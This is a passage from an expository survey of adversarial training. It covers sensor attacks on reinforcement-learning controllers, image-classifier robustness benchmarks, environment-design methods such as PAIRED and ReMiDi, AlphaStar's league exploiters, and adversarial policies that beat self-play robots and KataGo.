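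The CIFAR-10 results give some idea of how much gradients help an attacker. An attacker with access to the network cut its accuracy to 50.0% in seven steps. When Mądry and colleagues prepared the altered pictures on a separately trained copy, accuracy was 64.2%. A trial-and-error adversary has no gradients to follow, so if it finds no failure, the defender may be robust or the search may have been poor. A poor search is harder to rule out in control than in image recognition.

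### False sensor readings

Attacks on a controller's sensors lie between the two fields. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, a different team from the one that studied linear-quadratic games, model them as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. Each time step has four parts:

1. The system is in a true state s.
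2. The adversary replaces the reading of s with a false one, ν(s), from a set B(s) of nearby states.
3. The defender chooses its action from the false reading.
4. The simulator computes the next state and the reward from the true state and that action.

In one illustration, an adversary adds a small error to a car's satellite position, without touching the car itself, and the car plans a route that runs into a wall. A norm limits the size of the error, as in adversarial attacks on images, but the harm builds up over an episode, as in control problems.

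Zhang and colleagues proved that one can find the worst adversary against a fixed defender by repeatedly correcting a table of values, as in the exact methods for small games. Finding the best defender is harder. The best defender may have to choose actions at random, and sometimes no policy is best in every state, because doing better in one state means doing worse in another. In a three-state example, the adversary makes the defender mistake one state for another. The policy that is best without an attack then earns nothing, while a policy of random actions is unaffected and still earns some reward.

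They also proved a limit on the damage:

largest loss of return ≤ α × D.

D is the largest difference between the defender's action probabilities at a true state and at any false reading the adversary may substitute. The factor α is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest possible reward, or about 19,800 times that reward at a common discount factor of γ = 0.99. Since no attack can reduce the defender's total discounted reward by more than 200 times the largest possible reward, the bound is informative only when D is below about 1%.

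It is more useful as a guide to training. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty to ordinary training that applies when a slight change in the reading changes the action. At each state, the algorithm looks for the false reading that would change the action most, and the penalty grows with the size of that change. The table compares this method with ordinary training and with a direct copy of the classifier method, which attacks the readings in half of the training steps. Each cell gives the average return without an attack, then the return under the most damaging of five attacks.

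| Task | Ordinary training | Training under attack | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3168 / 734 | 174 / 42 | 3523 / 1403 |
| Walker2d | 4620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | 4912 / 2468 |
| Humanoid | 5271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 6624 / 6074 |

Training under attack failed even when nobody attacked the trained robot, so it had disrupted learning itself. The attack used in training was also weak, and barely affected the ordinary Walker2d robot. The result is evidence against using the classifier training method unchanged, but weaker evidence about what robots could learn from a better sensor adversary.

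The same pattern appears in the video game Pong. An ordinarily trained agent got the maximum score of 21, but fell to the minimum of −21 when an attacker changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range. An agent trained with half of the frames under attack also scored −21 when attacked, while an agent trained with the penalty still scored 21.

A small example shows why a defender that resists false readings can still do badly against forces. Take a system whose deviation x shrinks by 10% per step if left alone. The defender corrects a fraction k of the deviation it reads, the adversary can push with a force w, and the sensor has an error e:

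next x = 0.9x − k(x + e) + w.

The sensor penalty favours small reactions, which make the system worse at resisting a push. With a strong correction of k = 0.9, a steady push of 1 holds the system 1 unit from its target, and a steady sensor error of 1 holds it 0.9 units away. With a weak correction of k = 0.1, the same push holds it 5 units away and the same sensor error holds it 0.5 units away. With k = 0, the defender ignores its sensor, so false readings have no effect, but the push holds the system 10 units away.

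The conflict is not always this direct, and a smoother policy may well cope better with some physical changes, but researchers have to test for that separately. Zhang and colleagues point out that one earlier group trained robots on false readings but mainly tested them in altered environments, which measures a different property. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) likewise warns against confusing robustness to false readings with robustness to the worst changes in how the environment behaves, since researchers use the same name for both. A traffic scenario differs even more from sensor noise, because the car can fail even when every reading is correct if it has never learned what to do.

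### How robust are image classifiers now?

Unlike control, image classification has a precise limit on the attacker's changes, usable gradients and effects that don't accumulate over time. It also has a common test: RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* ranks published classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. On its CIFAR-10 leaderboard in late 2020, an undefended network scored 94.78% on unaltered pictures and 0.00% under attack. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 44.04% under attack, and the best entry scored 65.87%. Four published defences scored below 2%. Attacks designed for a particular defence can be more revealing, but the RobustBench team considers them too slow to standardize.

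*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 robust models on the leaderboards with ordinary ones, and reports that the best CIFAR-10 score under attack was 75.28% by July 2026. The table gives the most robust model on each of three benchmarks. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small pictures, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger photographs. The last column shows how much accuracy on unaltered pictures robust models lose, on average, compared with ordinary models of exactly the same design.

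| Benchmark | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, under attack | Average loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 14.0 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 |

The newest model on these leaderboards dates from 2024, so the figures may miss later progress. The best listed defence still fails on a quarter of CIFAR-10 images, after years of work against an attack budget known in advance. A controller trained against an adversary with a less clearly defined budget and a weaker search is unlikely to be easier to harden fully.

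A perfect score is probably impossible, because some attacks alter a picture so much that people misclassify it too. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test pictures that its best model got wrong under attack and showed them to a few people and to the language model GPT-4. On average, they did 25% worse on the altered versions than on the originals. The study classed 727 of the altered pictures as invalid and put human accuracy on the attacked test set at about 90%. It also projected how far better data and larger models could raise robustness, and the projection levelled off at almost the same figure. About 15 percentage points of the remaining gap would then be due to the classifiers' own errors, although the estimate of human accuracy rests on only a handful of viewers.

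### Does robustness cost ordinary performance?

The losses on unaltered pictures are consistent in Bunzel's comparison. Of the models he could match to an ordinary counterpart, only two did better than that counterpart, each by about 0.4 points. Tsipras and colleagues argue that such a loss can be unavoidable, and prove it for an artificial two-class task.

Each example in the task has a correct label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that equals the label 95% of the time, and many weak features. Each weak feature is the label times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. One weak feature is almost useless alone, but the average of 10,000 of them with η = 0.03 has the same sign as the label more than 99% of the time. If an adversary shifts every feature by 0.06 toward the wrong label, that average usually has the wrong sign, and a classifier that relies on it is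 right less than 1% of the time. The shift is too small to change the strong feature's sign, so a classifier that uses only that feature is still right 95% of the time.

No classifier can have both advantages. The strong feature misleads in 5% of cases, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has to follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of those cases. But an attacked example whose strong feature is correct looks exactly like one of those misleading cases, and following the weak features then gives the wrong answer. The classifier therefore gets at most a fifth of these attacked examples right, and they make up 95% of all examples, so its accuracy under attack is at most 19%. For a classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy, the limit is 76%.

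*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the adversary in this task does not produce proper adversarial examples. This is a serious objection because, with the numbers above, a typical attacked example is millions of times more likely to come from the class it now resembles than from its original class. The adversary has in effect changed the example's true class, whereas adding invisible noise to a picture of a panda does not change what the picture shows.

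*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) makes a different objection, based on real data. In the standard test sets, pictures of different classes are far enough apart that a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust. The paper concludes that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic" and looks for the cause in current training methods. Tsipras and colleagues had already allowed that, even if an ideal classifier exists, current networks may get part of their accuracy from fragile features and lose it when training stops them from using those features. The measured loss of accuracy is real either way, but better training could remove it only if the trade-off is not intrinsic.

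Robust training may have other benefits. Tsipras and colleagues found that the pixels that most affect a robust network's answer match what people see in a picture better than those that most affect an ordinary network's. However, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested robust ImageNet classifiers and found that robustness did not make them sort pictures as people do.

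In control, adversarial training sometimes improves performance in normal conditions. It made Pinto and colleagues' best robots better at two tasks and raised one power-grid controller's ordinary score, and the sensor penalty raised Humanoid's return by a quarter. By definition, no policy does better in normal conditions than the best policy for them, so in these cases ordinary training must have stopped short of that policy.

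Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. With a second learning algorithm, ordinary training reached a return of only 1,870 on Walker2d, and the penalty raised it to 4,540, about what the first algorithm achieved without any penalty. On Hopper, where the second algorithm already did well, the penalty lowered the return from 3,302 to 3,128. Humanoid, which has 376 numbers in its state and is hard to train, gained from the penalty even with the first algorithm.

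Reinforcement learning agents often stop improving too early because they have to collect their own data. Once an agent can walk passably, it mostly encounters the positions that its way of walking produces. An adversary pushes it into unfamiliar positions, where it can learn to recover. Tsipras and colleagues similarly found that adversarial training improved image classifiers' accuracy on unaltered images when there were few training images, but reduced it when there were many. If the same holds in control, the gains from an adversary should shrink as ordinary training gets better.

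Competitive games may be an exception to the trade-off between ordinary and robust performance. Tseng and colleagues argue that the two don't fundamentally conflict in Go, because the game is already zero-sum and adversarial. A player that no opponent could beat would not lose to ordinary opponents either.

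## How can the adversary be kept from posing impossible cases?

In Go, both players start from the same empty board and obey the same rules, but an adversary that designs the environment may be able to make the task impossible. It can wall off the goal of a maze or push a robot harder than the robot's motors can resist. Minimax training encourages this because the adversary's reward rises as the defender does worse. The defender then learns nothing. A learning algorithm makes an action more likely if it led to a higher return than usual and less likely if it led to a lower one. In a maze with no way through, every action leads to the same bad return, so the algorithm has no basis for favoring one action over another.

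Dennis and colleagues saw this happen with the simulated Hopper robot. Their minimax adversary applied extra torque to the robot's joints, at first with up to a tenth of the robot's own strength. They raised the limit to the robot's full strength over 300 rounds. The robot's reward then fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training.

Suppose an adversary can choose among three mazes. The defender earns up to 1 for reaching the goal, less if it takes longer, and 0 if it never gets there.

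| Maze | Best possible return | Defender's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hard maze | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Sealed room | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A minimax adversary minimizes the defender's return, so it picks the sealed room. An adversary that maximizes regret, the best possible return minus the defender's, picks the hard maze. Regret is zero in the open room because the defender has already mastered it, and zero in the sealed room because no policy could do better there.

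With random generation, the agent would spend two-thirds of its training on mazes from which it learns nothing. The decision rules behind the three methods (Laplace's for random generation, Wald's for minimax and Savage's for regret) can also lead to different choices of the best policy. Dennis and colleagues show this with two small examples in which a success earns at least 75 and a failure at most 0.

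In the first example, one policy earns 0 in both of two cases. Another earns 100 in the first case and −1 in the second, where success is impossible. Wald's rule ranks the policy that always fails higher, because its worst result is 0 rather than −1. In the second example, one policy earns 75 in all five cases, while each of five others earns 100 in four cases and 0 in the remaining one. Laplace's rule ranks the policies that sometimes fail higher, because they average 80. In both examples, Savage's rule selects the policy that succeeds wherever success is possible.

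### Using a second agent to show that a case is solvable

Computing regret requires the best possible return, which is usually unknown in a complicated environment. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent, the antagonist, which attempts the same task as the defender but is on the adversary's side. Their method is called Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), and it repeats four steps:

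1. The adversary builds a case. In the maze experiments it had a grid of 13 by 13 squares, on which it placed the starting point, the goal and then up to 50 blocks, one at a time.
2. The defender and the antagonist each attempt the case several times, separately.
3. The program estimates the regret as (antagonist's best return) − (defender's average return).
4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this number, and the defender learns to reduce it.

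In a sealed room both agents get 0, so the adversary earns nothing. It earns the most from a case that the antagonist solves and the defender does not. If agents get higher returns for faster solutions, the adversary does best by choosing the easiest such case. For example, if two mazes both defeat the defender, the adversary earns more from one that the antagonist solves for a return of 0.9 than from one it solves for 0.5. Once the defender has learned the easier maze, the adversary has to find a harder one, so the difficulty rises without anyone setting a schedule. Dennis and colleagues call the general problem of generating useful training cases "unsupervised environment design."

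On Hopper, the PAIRED adversary kept the task feasible even at full strength. The resulting policy also handled unfamiliar masses and friction better than the minimax policy did.

In the maze experiments, Dennis and colleagues tested the defenders on layouts they had never seen. All three training methods coped well when only the number of blocks changed, although defenders trained against a minimax adversary did significantly worse with 50 blocks. PAIRED had a large advantage on hard layouts designed by a person. On the Labyrinth layout, PAIRED's defenders reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for those trained against a minimax adversary and 0% for those trained on random mazes. On the layout called Maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. Each figure comes from 50 trials, ten for each of five training runs.

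The result depended heavily on how the adversary placed things. When it instead went through the grid square by square and chose what to put in each, the length of the paths that agents learned to solve fell from about 15 steps to about 2. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained adversary of this kind builds mostly impossible mazes. Both agents then fail, so the regret is zero and the adversary can't learn from it how to improve.

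### What the guarantee requires

Dennis and colleagues prove that a policy with the smallest possible worst-case regret succeeds in every solvable case, if three conditions hold:

- Every outcome is either a success or a failure, and every success earns more than any failure.
- The gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of returns among successes, and larger than the spread among failures.
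- A single policy exists that succeeds in every solvable case.

The proof uses the policy in the third condition, whose regret is always below the gap because it loses at most the spread among successes in a solvable case and at most the spread among failures in an impossible one. A policy that fails a solvable case has a regret at least as large as the gap in that case, so it cannot have the smallest worst-case regret.

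The second condition is easy to break. In Dennis and colleagues' mazes, an agent receives a reward between 0.1 and almost 1 for reaching the goal, depending on how long it takes, and 0 for failing. Rewards for success vary by about 0.9, but the slowest success earns only 0.1 more than failure, so the theorem does not cover these mazes. A reward between 0.6 and 1 for success would satisfy the condition and still favor speed.

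The theorem also describes an ideal policy, which training may never find. A second theorem states that PAIRED produces this policy if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist, acting together, cannot do better. If they do not coordinate, an equilibrium guarantees only that the defender does at least as well as the antagonist in every case, which means little if the antagonist is weak. In practice, PAIRED also treats a solvable case as impossible if neither the defender nor the antagonist has learned to solve it.

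### Noisy estimates and unstable training

PAIRED has three agents learning at once, and its regret estimate is noisy. Dennis and colleagues found that the agents learned to solve longer mazes when they trained on their ordinary reward and only the adversary trained on regret. A likely reason is that the defender's regret rises whenever the antagonist has a lucky run, which the defender can neither see nor influence. (Their transfer results nevertheless came from agents trained on regret.)

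Estimating regret from the antagonist's best attempt can also count luck as skill. Suppose a fair coin toss decides the outcome of a case, with a return of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The antagonist's best return over four attempts averages 0.94, while the defender's return averages 0.50. The estimated regret is 0.44, although no policy could win more often than the defender.

*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) examines why PAIRED often does worse than its theory suggests. The adversary receives a single reward after building a whole maze, so it has difficulty learning which blocks helped. In the paper's maze experiments, the adversary settled too early on a narrow range of designs.

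A different problem appeared in a car-racing game, where the adversary drew each track by placing 12 points. The first tracks happened to suit the antagonist, and the defender never caught up. The adversary then earned its reward from simple tracks that the antagonist drove well and the defender drove badly. After 5 million training steps, the defender still could not drive round a simple circular track.

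Mediratta and colleagues tried two remedies. One is an entropy bonus, which rewards the agents for varying their choices. The other trains the defender partly to imitate the antagonist, which has already found a solution. The table shows the average success rate on 12 test mazes after training on mazes with at most 25 blocks. For comparison, it includes Robust Prioritized Level Replay (Robust PLR), a method with no learned adversary that generates random mazes, keeps those with the highest estimated regret and trains the defender only on these.

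| Method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% |
| PAIRED with imitation | 18% |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus | 45% |
| PAIRED with both | 59% |
| Robust PLR | 64% |

Imitation helped only when combined with the entropy bonus, and even then PAIRED did no better than filtering random mazes. In the racing game, PAIRED clearly beat Robust PLR when it used the entropy bonus and both agents imitated each other. In mazes with up to 60 blocks, the entropy bonus worked best without imitation. An engineer would therefore have to tune the remedies for each new task.

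In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) argue that PAIRED is unlikely to reach the equilibrium its guarantees require, because both sides are neural networks. Their adversary chooses from a fixed list of cases and learns only how often to pick each one, with a bonus that keeps it from concentrating on a single case. It learns much faster than the defender, much like the adversary in the double loop that is stable for linear-quadratic problems. They prove that this training converges to a point where neither side can gain much by a small change. However, the adversary can't invent a case that isn't on the list, and their experiments dropped some of the proof's assumptions because performance was better without them.

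### When regret cannot fall any further

The defender can have high regret even when it has nothing left to learn. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a corridor that ends in a T-junction. The goal is on the left in one maze and on the right in another, but the two mazes look identical to the defender. It earns 1 for turning the correct way and −1 for turning the wrong way. Each maze is solvable on its own, but a policy that has to handle both can only guess, so its average return is 0 and its regret is 1 in each.

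In Beukman and colleagues' ordinary mazes, reaching the goal earns at most 0.9, so regret cannot exceed 0.9. An adversary that maximizes regret therefore ends up choosing only T-mazes, and the defender stops improving on ordinary ones. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. The guarantee from Dennis and colleagues does not help, because no single policy can succeed in every solvable case. The same could happen in driving, where a car often cannot detect what is behind a parked lorry.

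Beukman and colleagues' algorithm, ReMiDi, trains in rounds:

1. Train the defender against a regret-maximizing adversary for a fixed number of steps.
2. Set aside the cases that this adversary chose, along with any that look the same to the defender, and stop changing how the defender acts in those situations.
3. Train the defender against a new adversary that can choose only from the remaining cases.
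4. Repeat, for perhaps four rounds in all.

If each round reaches its equilibrium, the overall worst-case regret stays at its minimum, and the worst regret among the remaining cases falls or stays the same.

One experiment used a game with 64 levers, in which the correct lever earns 1 and any other earns −1. The adversary can hide the answer from the defender, and doing so multiplies the rewards by ten. Random guessing then has a regret of about 19.7, while regret never exceeds 2 when the answer is visible. Robust PLR had exact regret values but still trained almost entirely on hidden answers, and its defender did badly even when it could see the correct lever. ReMiDi's defender always chose correctly when it could see the answer and did as well as guessing allows when it could not.

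The results were similar for simulated robots that had to walk in some episodes and guess an arbitrary action in others. ReMiDi's average return for walking was 344 on Walker and 321 on Half-Cheetah, compared with 126 and −19 for Robust PLR.

Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to produce stagnation, and they acknowledge that it has not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. One reason may be that the usual estimates of regret are too inaccurate to steer the adversary towards such cases. ReMiDi also requires knowing which cases can look alike to the defender. They could compute this exactly in their small environments, but it would be hard for real traffic.

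### Choosing cases the defender sometimes solves

Instead of estimating regret, a training program can choose cases by the defender's success rate, p. The method behind *No Regrets* (2024), called Sampling for Learnability, generates random cases, runs the defender on each of them and trains it on those with the highest

learnability = p(1 − p).

This score is 0 when the defender always fails or always succeeds, and peaks at 0.25 when it succeeds half the time. If the defender solves the hard maze from the first table in one attempt out of eight, that maze scores 0.11, while the open and sealed rooms both score 0. Computing the score requires neither an antagonist nor knowledge of the best possible return. Monette and colleagues note that p(1 − p) is the variance of a result that is either 0 or 1, and use this to extend learnability to returns of any size.

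One argument for learnability is that other methods estimate regret poorly. *TRACED* (2025) explains that the best policy is unknown in complex environments, so researchers replace regret with a quantity they can measure. One common substitute, positive value loss, averages how much better the defender does than it predicted. Another, maximum Monte Carlo, compares the defender's predictions with the best return it has achieved so far in the same case.

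*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) points out that both substitutes favour cases the defender already solves often. On a very hard case, the defender is more likely to fall short of its predicted return than to exceed it, and it seldom earns a high return for maximum Monte Carlo to use as a comparison. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts learnability for a similar reason, citing the finding in *No Regrets* that the two substitutes correlate poorly with learnability.

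Learnability is a sensible guide to what the defender can learn next, but it doesn't protect against the worst case. A solvable case that the defender always fails scores 0, the same as a sealed room, although its true regret may be the highest. A case that the defender fails once in a thousand attempts scores only 0.001. An engineer hardening a nearly finished system may care most about these two kinds of failure. Learnability also doesn't fix stagnation in the T-maze, where guessing succeeds half the time and so keeps the score at its maximum.

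Estimating p also takes many trials. A defender that solves a maze 1% of the time has a 90% chance of failing ten attempts in a row, which would make the maze look impossible.

Mead and colleagues tested several of these methods in mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the agent can ignore both, but in a few the door blocks the only route, so the agent must fetch the key first. Sampling for Learnability did poorly on tests that required the key. PLR, the predecessor of Robust PLR, did extremely badly with either of the usual substitutes for regret.

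Mead and colleagues propose a different estimate. It is the best result the defender predicted for itself at any point in an episode, minus the result it achieved. PLR did much better with this score. But the defender's predictions can be too optimistic, which may give an impossible maze a high score. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any maze the defender has never solved. This also discards solvable mazes that are still too hard for the defender.

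They also trained an adversary to build the maze while the defender explores it. The adversary gets feedback throughout the episode and doesn't have to design parts of the maze that the defender never sees. This method produced the best results in the key mazes, and its lead grew when the training mazes were 17 or 21 squares wide instead of 13, because random generation seldom makes the key necessary in a large maze. Training took about four times as long as with PLR.

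### Budgets and curricula built from failures

The simplest way to prevent impossible cases is to limit the adversary's budget. This works if an engineer knows roughly how large a budget makes cases impossible, but a cautious limit also excludes hard cases that the defender could have learned to handle. Raising the limit gradually gives the defender time to learn, but somebody still has to decide where to stop. Some fields use more specific limits, such as requiring the adversary to always leave a car some way to avoid a crash, or making it favour likely aircraft encounters over unlikely ones.

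A program can also accept only cases where the defender's score falls within a chosen range. POET, an earlier method that evolves obstacle courses and the agents that run them, did this on a two-legged walking task by accepting only courses on which an agent scored between 50 and 300. This filters out sealed rooms, but also solvable courses on which the agent does very badly. An engineer has to choose the range by hand for each task, and Dennis and colleagues add that generating and testing courses only to discard them wastes a lot of computation.

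Song and Schneider (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Genetic Curriculum*, build the training set from whatever the defender currently fails. They describe each scenario by the list of numbers that the simulator would otherwise draw at random, such as the size of an obstacle or the moment when a motor loses power. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Freeze the defender and test it on 100 random scenarios.
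2. Keep the ones it fails, and make new scenarios by splicing together parts of two failures. Shorter lists are more likely to be chosen as parents, which helps to strip out details that had nothing to do with the failure.
3. Occasionally splice in some fresh random numbers, test the new scenarios and repeat until there are enough failures, between 100 and 300 depending on the task.
4. Train the defender on these failures, then start again.

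Song and Schneider compared the method with ordinary training, RARL and PRMDP, another adversarial method. In PRMDP, the adversary interferes with the defender's actions. The table shows how often the trained defenders failed in randomly generated test scenarios. The first task is an obstacle course for a two-legged walker, and the other four involve motors or engines that lose power.

| Task | Ordinary training | RARL | PRMDP | Genetic Curriculum |
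|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, random obstacles | 10.2% | 91.3% | 11.2% | 4.0% |
| Walker, motor faults | 3.6% | 6.0% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| Lunar lander | 5.2% | 73.6% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Walker with payload | 4.3% | 79.0% | 3.9% | 2.4% |
| Hopper with payload | 13.0% | 85.6% | 12.5% | 7.3% |

Genetic Curriculum had the lowest failure rate on every task, although some of its leads are small compared with the variation between training runs. RARL did so badly that its adversary was probably too strong for most of these tasks. Song and Schneider used one setting for the adversary on all five tasks, and RARL might have done better with a budget suited to each. The test scenarios were random, so the table also doesn't show how the defenders would do against a new adversary.

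Further tests on the obstacle course suggest that failures are useful for training only if they resemble one another. When Song and Schneider trained the defender on unrelated random failures, it failed 24.5% of the time, more than twice as often as after ordinary training. It failed 33.3% of the time when trained on a single failure at a time, and 8.5% when trained on spliced scenarios without fresh random numbers. Song and Schneider argue that a skill learned in one scenario carries over more easily to a similar one, but that some variety is needed to cover the full range.

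Genetic Curriculum never checks whether a scenario is solvable. This seems to have done little harm in these benchmarks. When Song and Schneider took a scenario that a finished defender kept failing and trained a new agent on it alone, the new agent learned to solve it. The hard part was finding one policy that could handle all the scenarios. In an environment with many impossible scenarios, the training set would fill up with them, because the defender fails them every time. Training a new agent on each failed scenario could identify the solvable ones, but each check would require a separate training run, and the new agent's failure would still not prove that a scenario is impossible.

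## How well does it harden game-playing systems?

Games offer nearly ideal conditions for adversarial training. The rules are exact, and a program practices in the same environment where it plays its real matches, so there is no simulation gap. Losing a practice game uses up only computing time. In a competitive game, the opponent is a natural adversary, limited to legal moves. Tseng and colleagues argue that if researchers cannot make even the best Go programs robust, more open-ended systems will probably be harder still. The comparison is imperfect, because a Go program has to withstand every legal strategy, while most drivers a self-driving car meets are not trying to cause a crash.

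### Self-play and its blind spots

Many of the strongest game programs learn by self-play, which means training against current or past copies of themselves. IBM researchers used it in 1992 for the backgammon program TD-Gammon, and DeepMind later used it for AlphaZero, which mastered Go, chess and shogi. The opponent improves along with the agent, so it is rarely much too weak or too strong. Idealized versions of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, where no opponent can exploit the agent.

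Real self-play can cycle instead, as alternating updates can. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors, where newer copies of an agent switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each copy beats the one before it, but the agent forgets how to beat older ones and makes no overall progress. This cannot happen in a transitive game, where a ranking of the players is enough to predict who beats whom.

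One remedy is fictitious self-play, in which the agent trains against a mixture of all its past versions. In two-player zero-sum games, this mixture converges to an equilibrium if the agent finds its best reply each time. But if none of these past versions plays the moves that would expose a weakness, training gives the agent no signal to correct it.

### AlphaStar's exploiters

DeepMind ran into both problems with StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. A player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and cannot see everything the opponent is doing. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe how their program AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players and then trained in a "league" of twelve agents:

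- Three main agents, one for each of the game's three races, learned to beat everyone.
- Three main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents and expose their weaknesses.
- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat.

The program regularly added frozen copies of all twelve agents to the league as opponents. Once a main exploiter had beaten all three main agents in more than 70% of its games, or had run out of time, the program reset it to its starting point, an imitator of human play. These resets encouraged the exploiters to find different weaknesses. An exploiter that exposed a weakness in the main agents was useful even if it was easy to beat.

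A main agent played 35% of its games against current main agents and 50% against past members of the league. The rest were mostly against past exploiters and opponents it had forgotten how to beat. Among past members, the program chose each opponent with a probability proportional to

(1 − x)ᵖ,

where x is the agent's chance of beating that opponent and p sets how strongly the choice favours hard ones. With p = 2 and three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, it would play them in about 1%, 23% and 76% of these games. Vinyals and colleagues describe this as a smooth approximation to minimax training. When an exploiter was winning less than 20% of its games, the program instead used the weight x(1 − x), the same formula as learnability, to find opponents near its own level.

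After 44 days of training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the game's official server. In a smaller experiment with one map and one race, Vinyals and colleagues measured what the exploiters contributed. Main agents trained without exploiters reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. By the usual Elo formula, main agents trained with both kinds of exploiter would win about 84% of games against those trained with neither, who were rated 284 points lower.

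The same experiments show that a system can have a high rating even if it has forgotten some of what it learned. Pure self-play scored 1,519, almost as high as the mixture of self-play and past opponents. But its win rate against the past version it did worst against averaged only 46%, compared with about 70% for the mixture.

These results show that exploiters produce stronger players, but they are weaker evidence that AlphaStar had no serious flaws left. It played under anonymous accounts, so its human opponents could not study it over many games. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that this evaluation did not directly measure how easily opponents could exploit it through repeated play. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player, said he could still spot some of its weaknesses. A later paper, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, reports that exploiters trained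 to pursue specified goals were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's exploiters, which had no such goals.

### Opponents that win by behaving strangely

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated robots that other researchers had already trained through self-play for contests such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. In one contest, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line while another humanoid tries to block it. Gleave and colleagues kept the runner's policy fixed and trained a new blocker, rewarding it only for winning. Because the runner was no longer learning, this was an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. It took 20 million time steps, under 3% of what the original agents' training had taken.

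The new blocker won 86% of its games without standing up. It fell to the ground and lay in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. A normal blocker, which tried to get in the way, won 47% of its games.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker from the runner by replacing its observations of the blocker's position with fixed values. The table shows how often each blocker won.

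| | Normal blocker | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Runner sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Runner cannot see the blocker | 78% | 1% |

The adversary therefore won by affecting what the runner saw. The runner accurately observed a real body, unlike in an attack on its sensors. Strange behavior alone was not enough, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of their games. Training had found positions that happened to disrupt this particular runner.

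The attack had limits. In humanoid sumo, where a wrestler that falls over loses, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three defenders fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary did worse than normal opponents against the other two. It also did much worse when the wrestlers were four-legged robots, where each wrestler observes 15 numbers for its opponent's joint positions instead of 24. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an adversary has more ways to confuse a defender when it controls more of what the defender observes.

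Gleave and colleagues also tried to harden the runner by training it further against the adversary. The adversary's win rate fell to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. Training against both opponents mostly prevented this, although the normal blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48%. They then trained fresh adversaries against the hardened runners. These adversaries lay down where the runners would trip over them, and won at least as often as the first adversary had. The training had apparently made the runners harder to confuse at a distance but left them vulnerable to tripping.

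### The attack on KataGo

These robots were not very good at their games, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and the player who controls more of the board wins. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead from the promising moves. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of future positions the program examines before each move. KataGo played about as well as a top-100 European player with no search, and was much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits.

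Wang and colleagues trained a smaller, randomly initialized network in games against a frozen KataGo. When looking ahead, the smaller network used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones when it won often enough.

The first successful adversary used only 0.13% of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It lured KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues fixed this with a simple rule that stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

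The researchers repeated the attack against the patched program and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary sets up a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones join into a ring, which the adversary gradually encloses from outside and captures. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group in time, as even an amateur would. But KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

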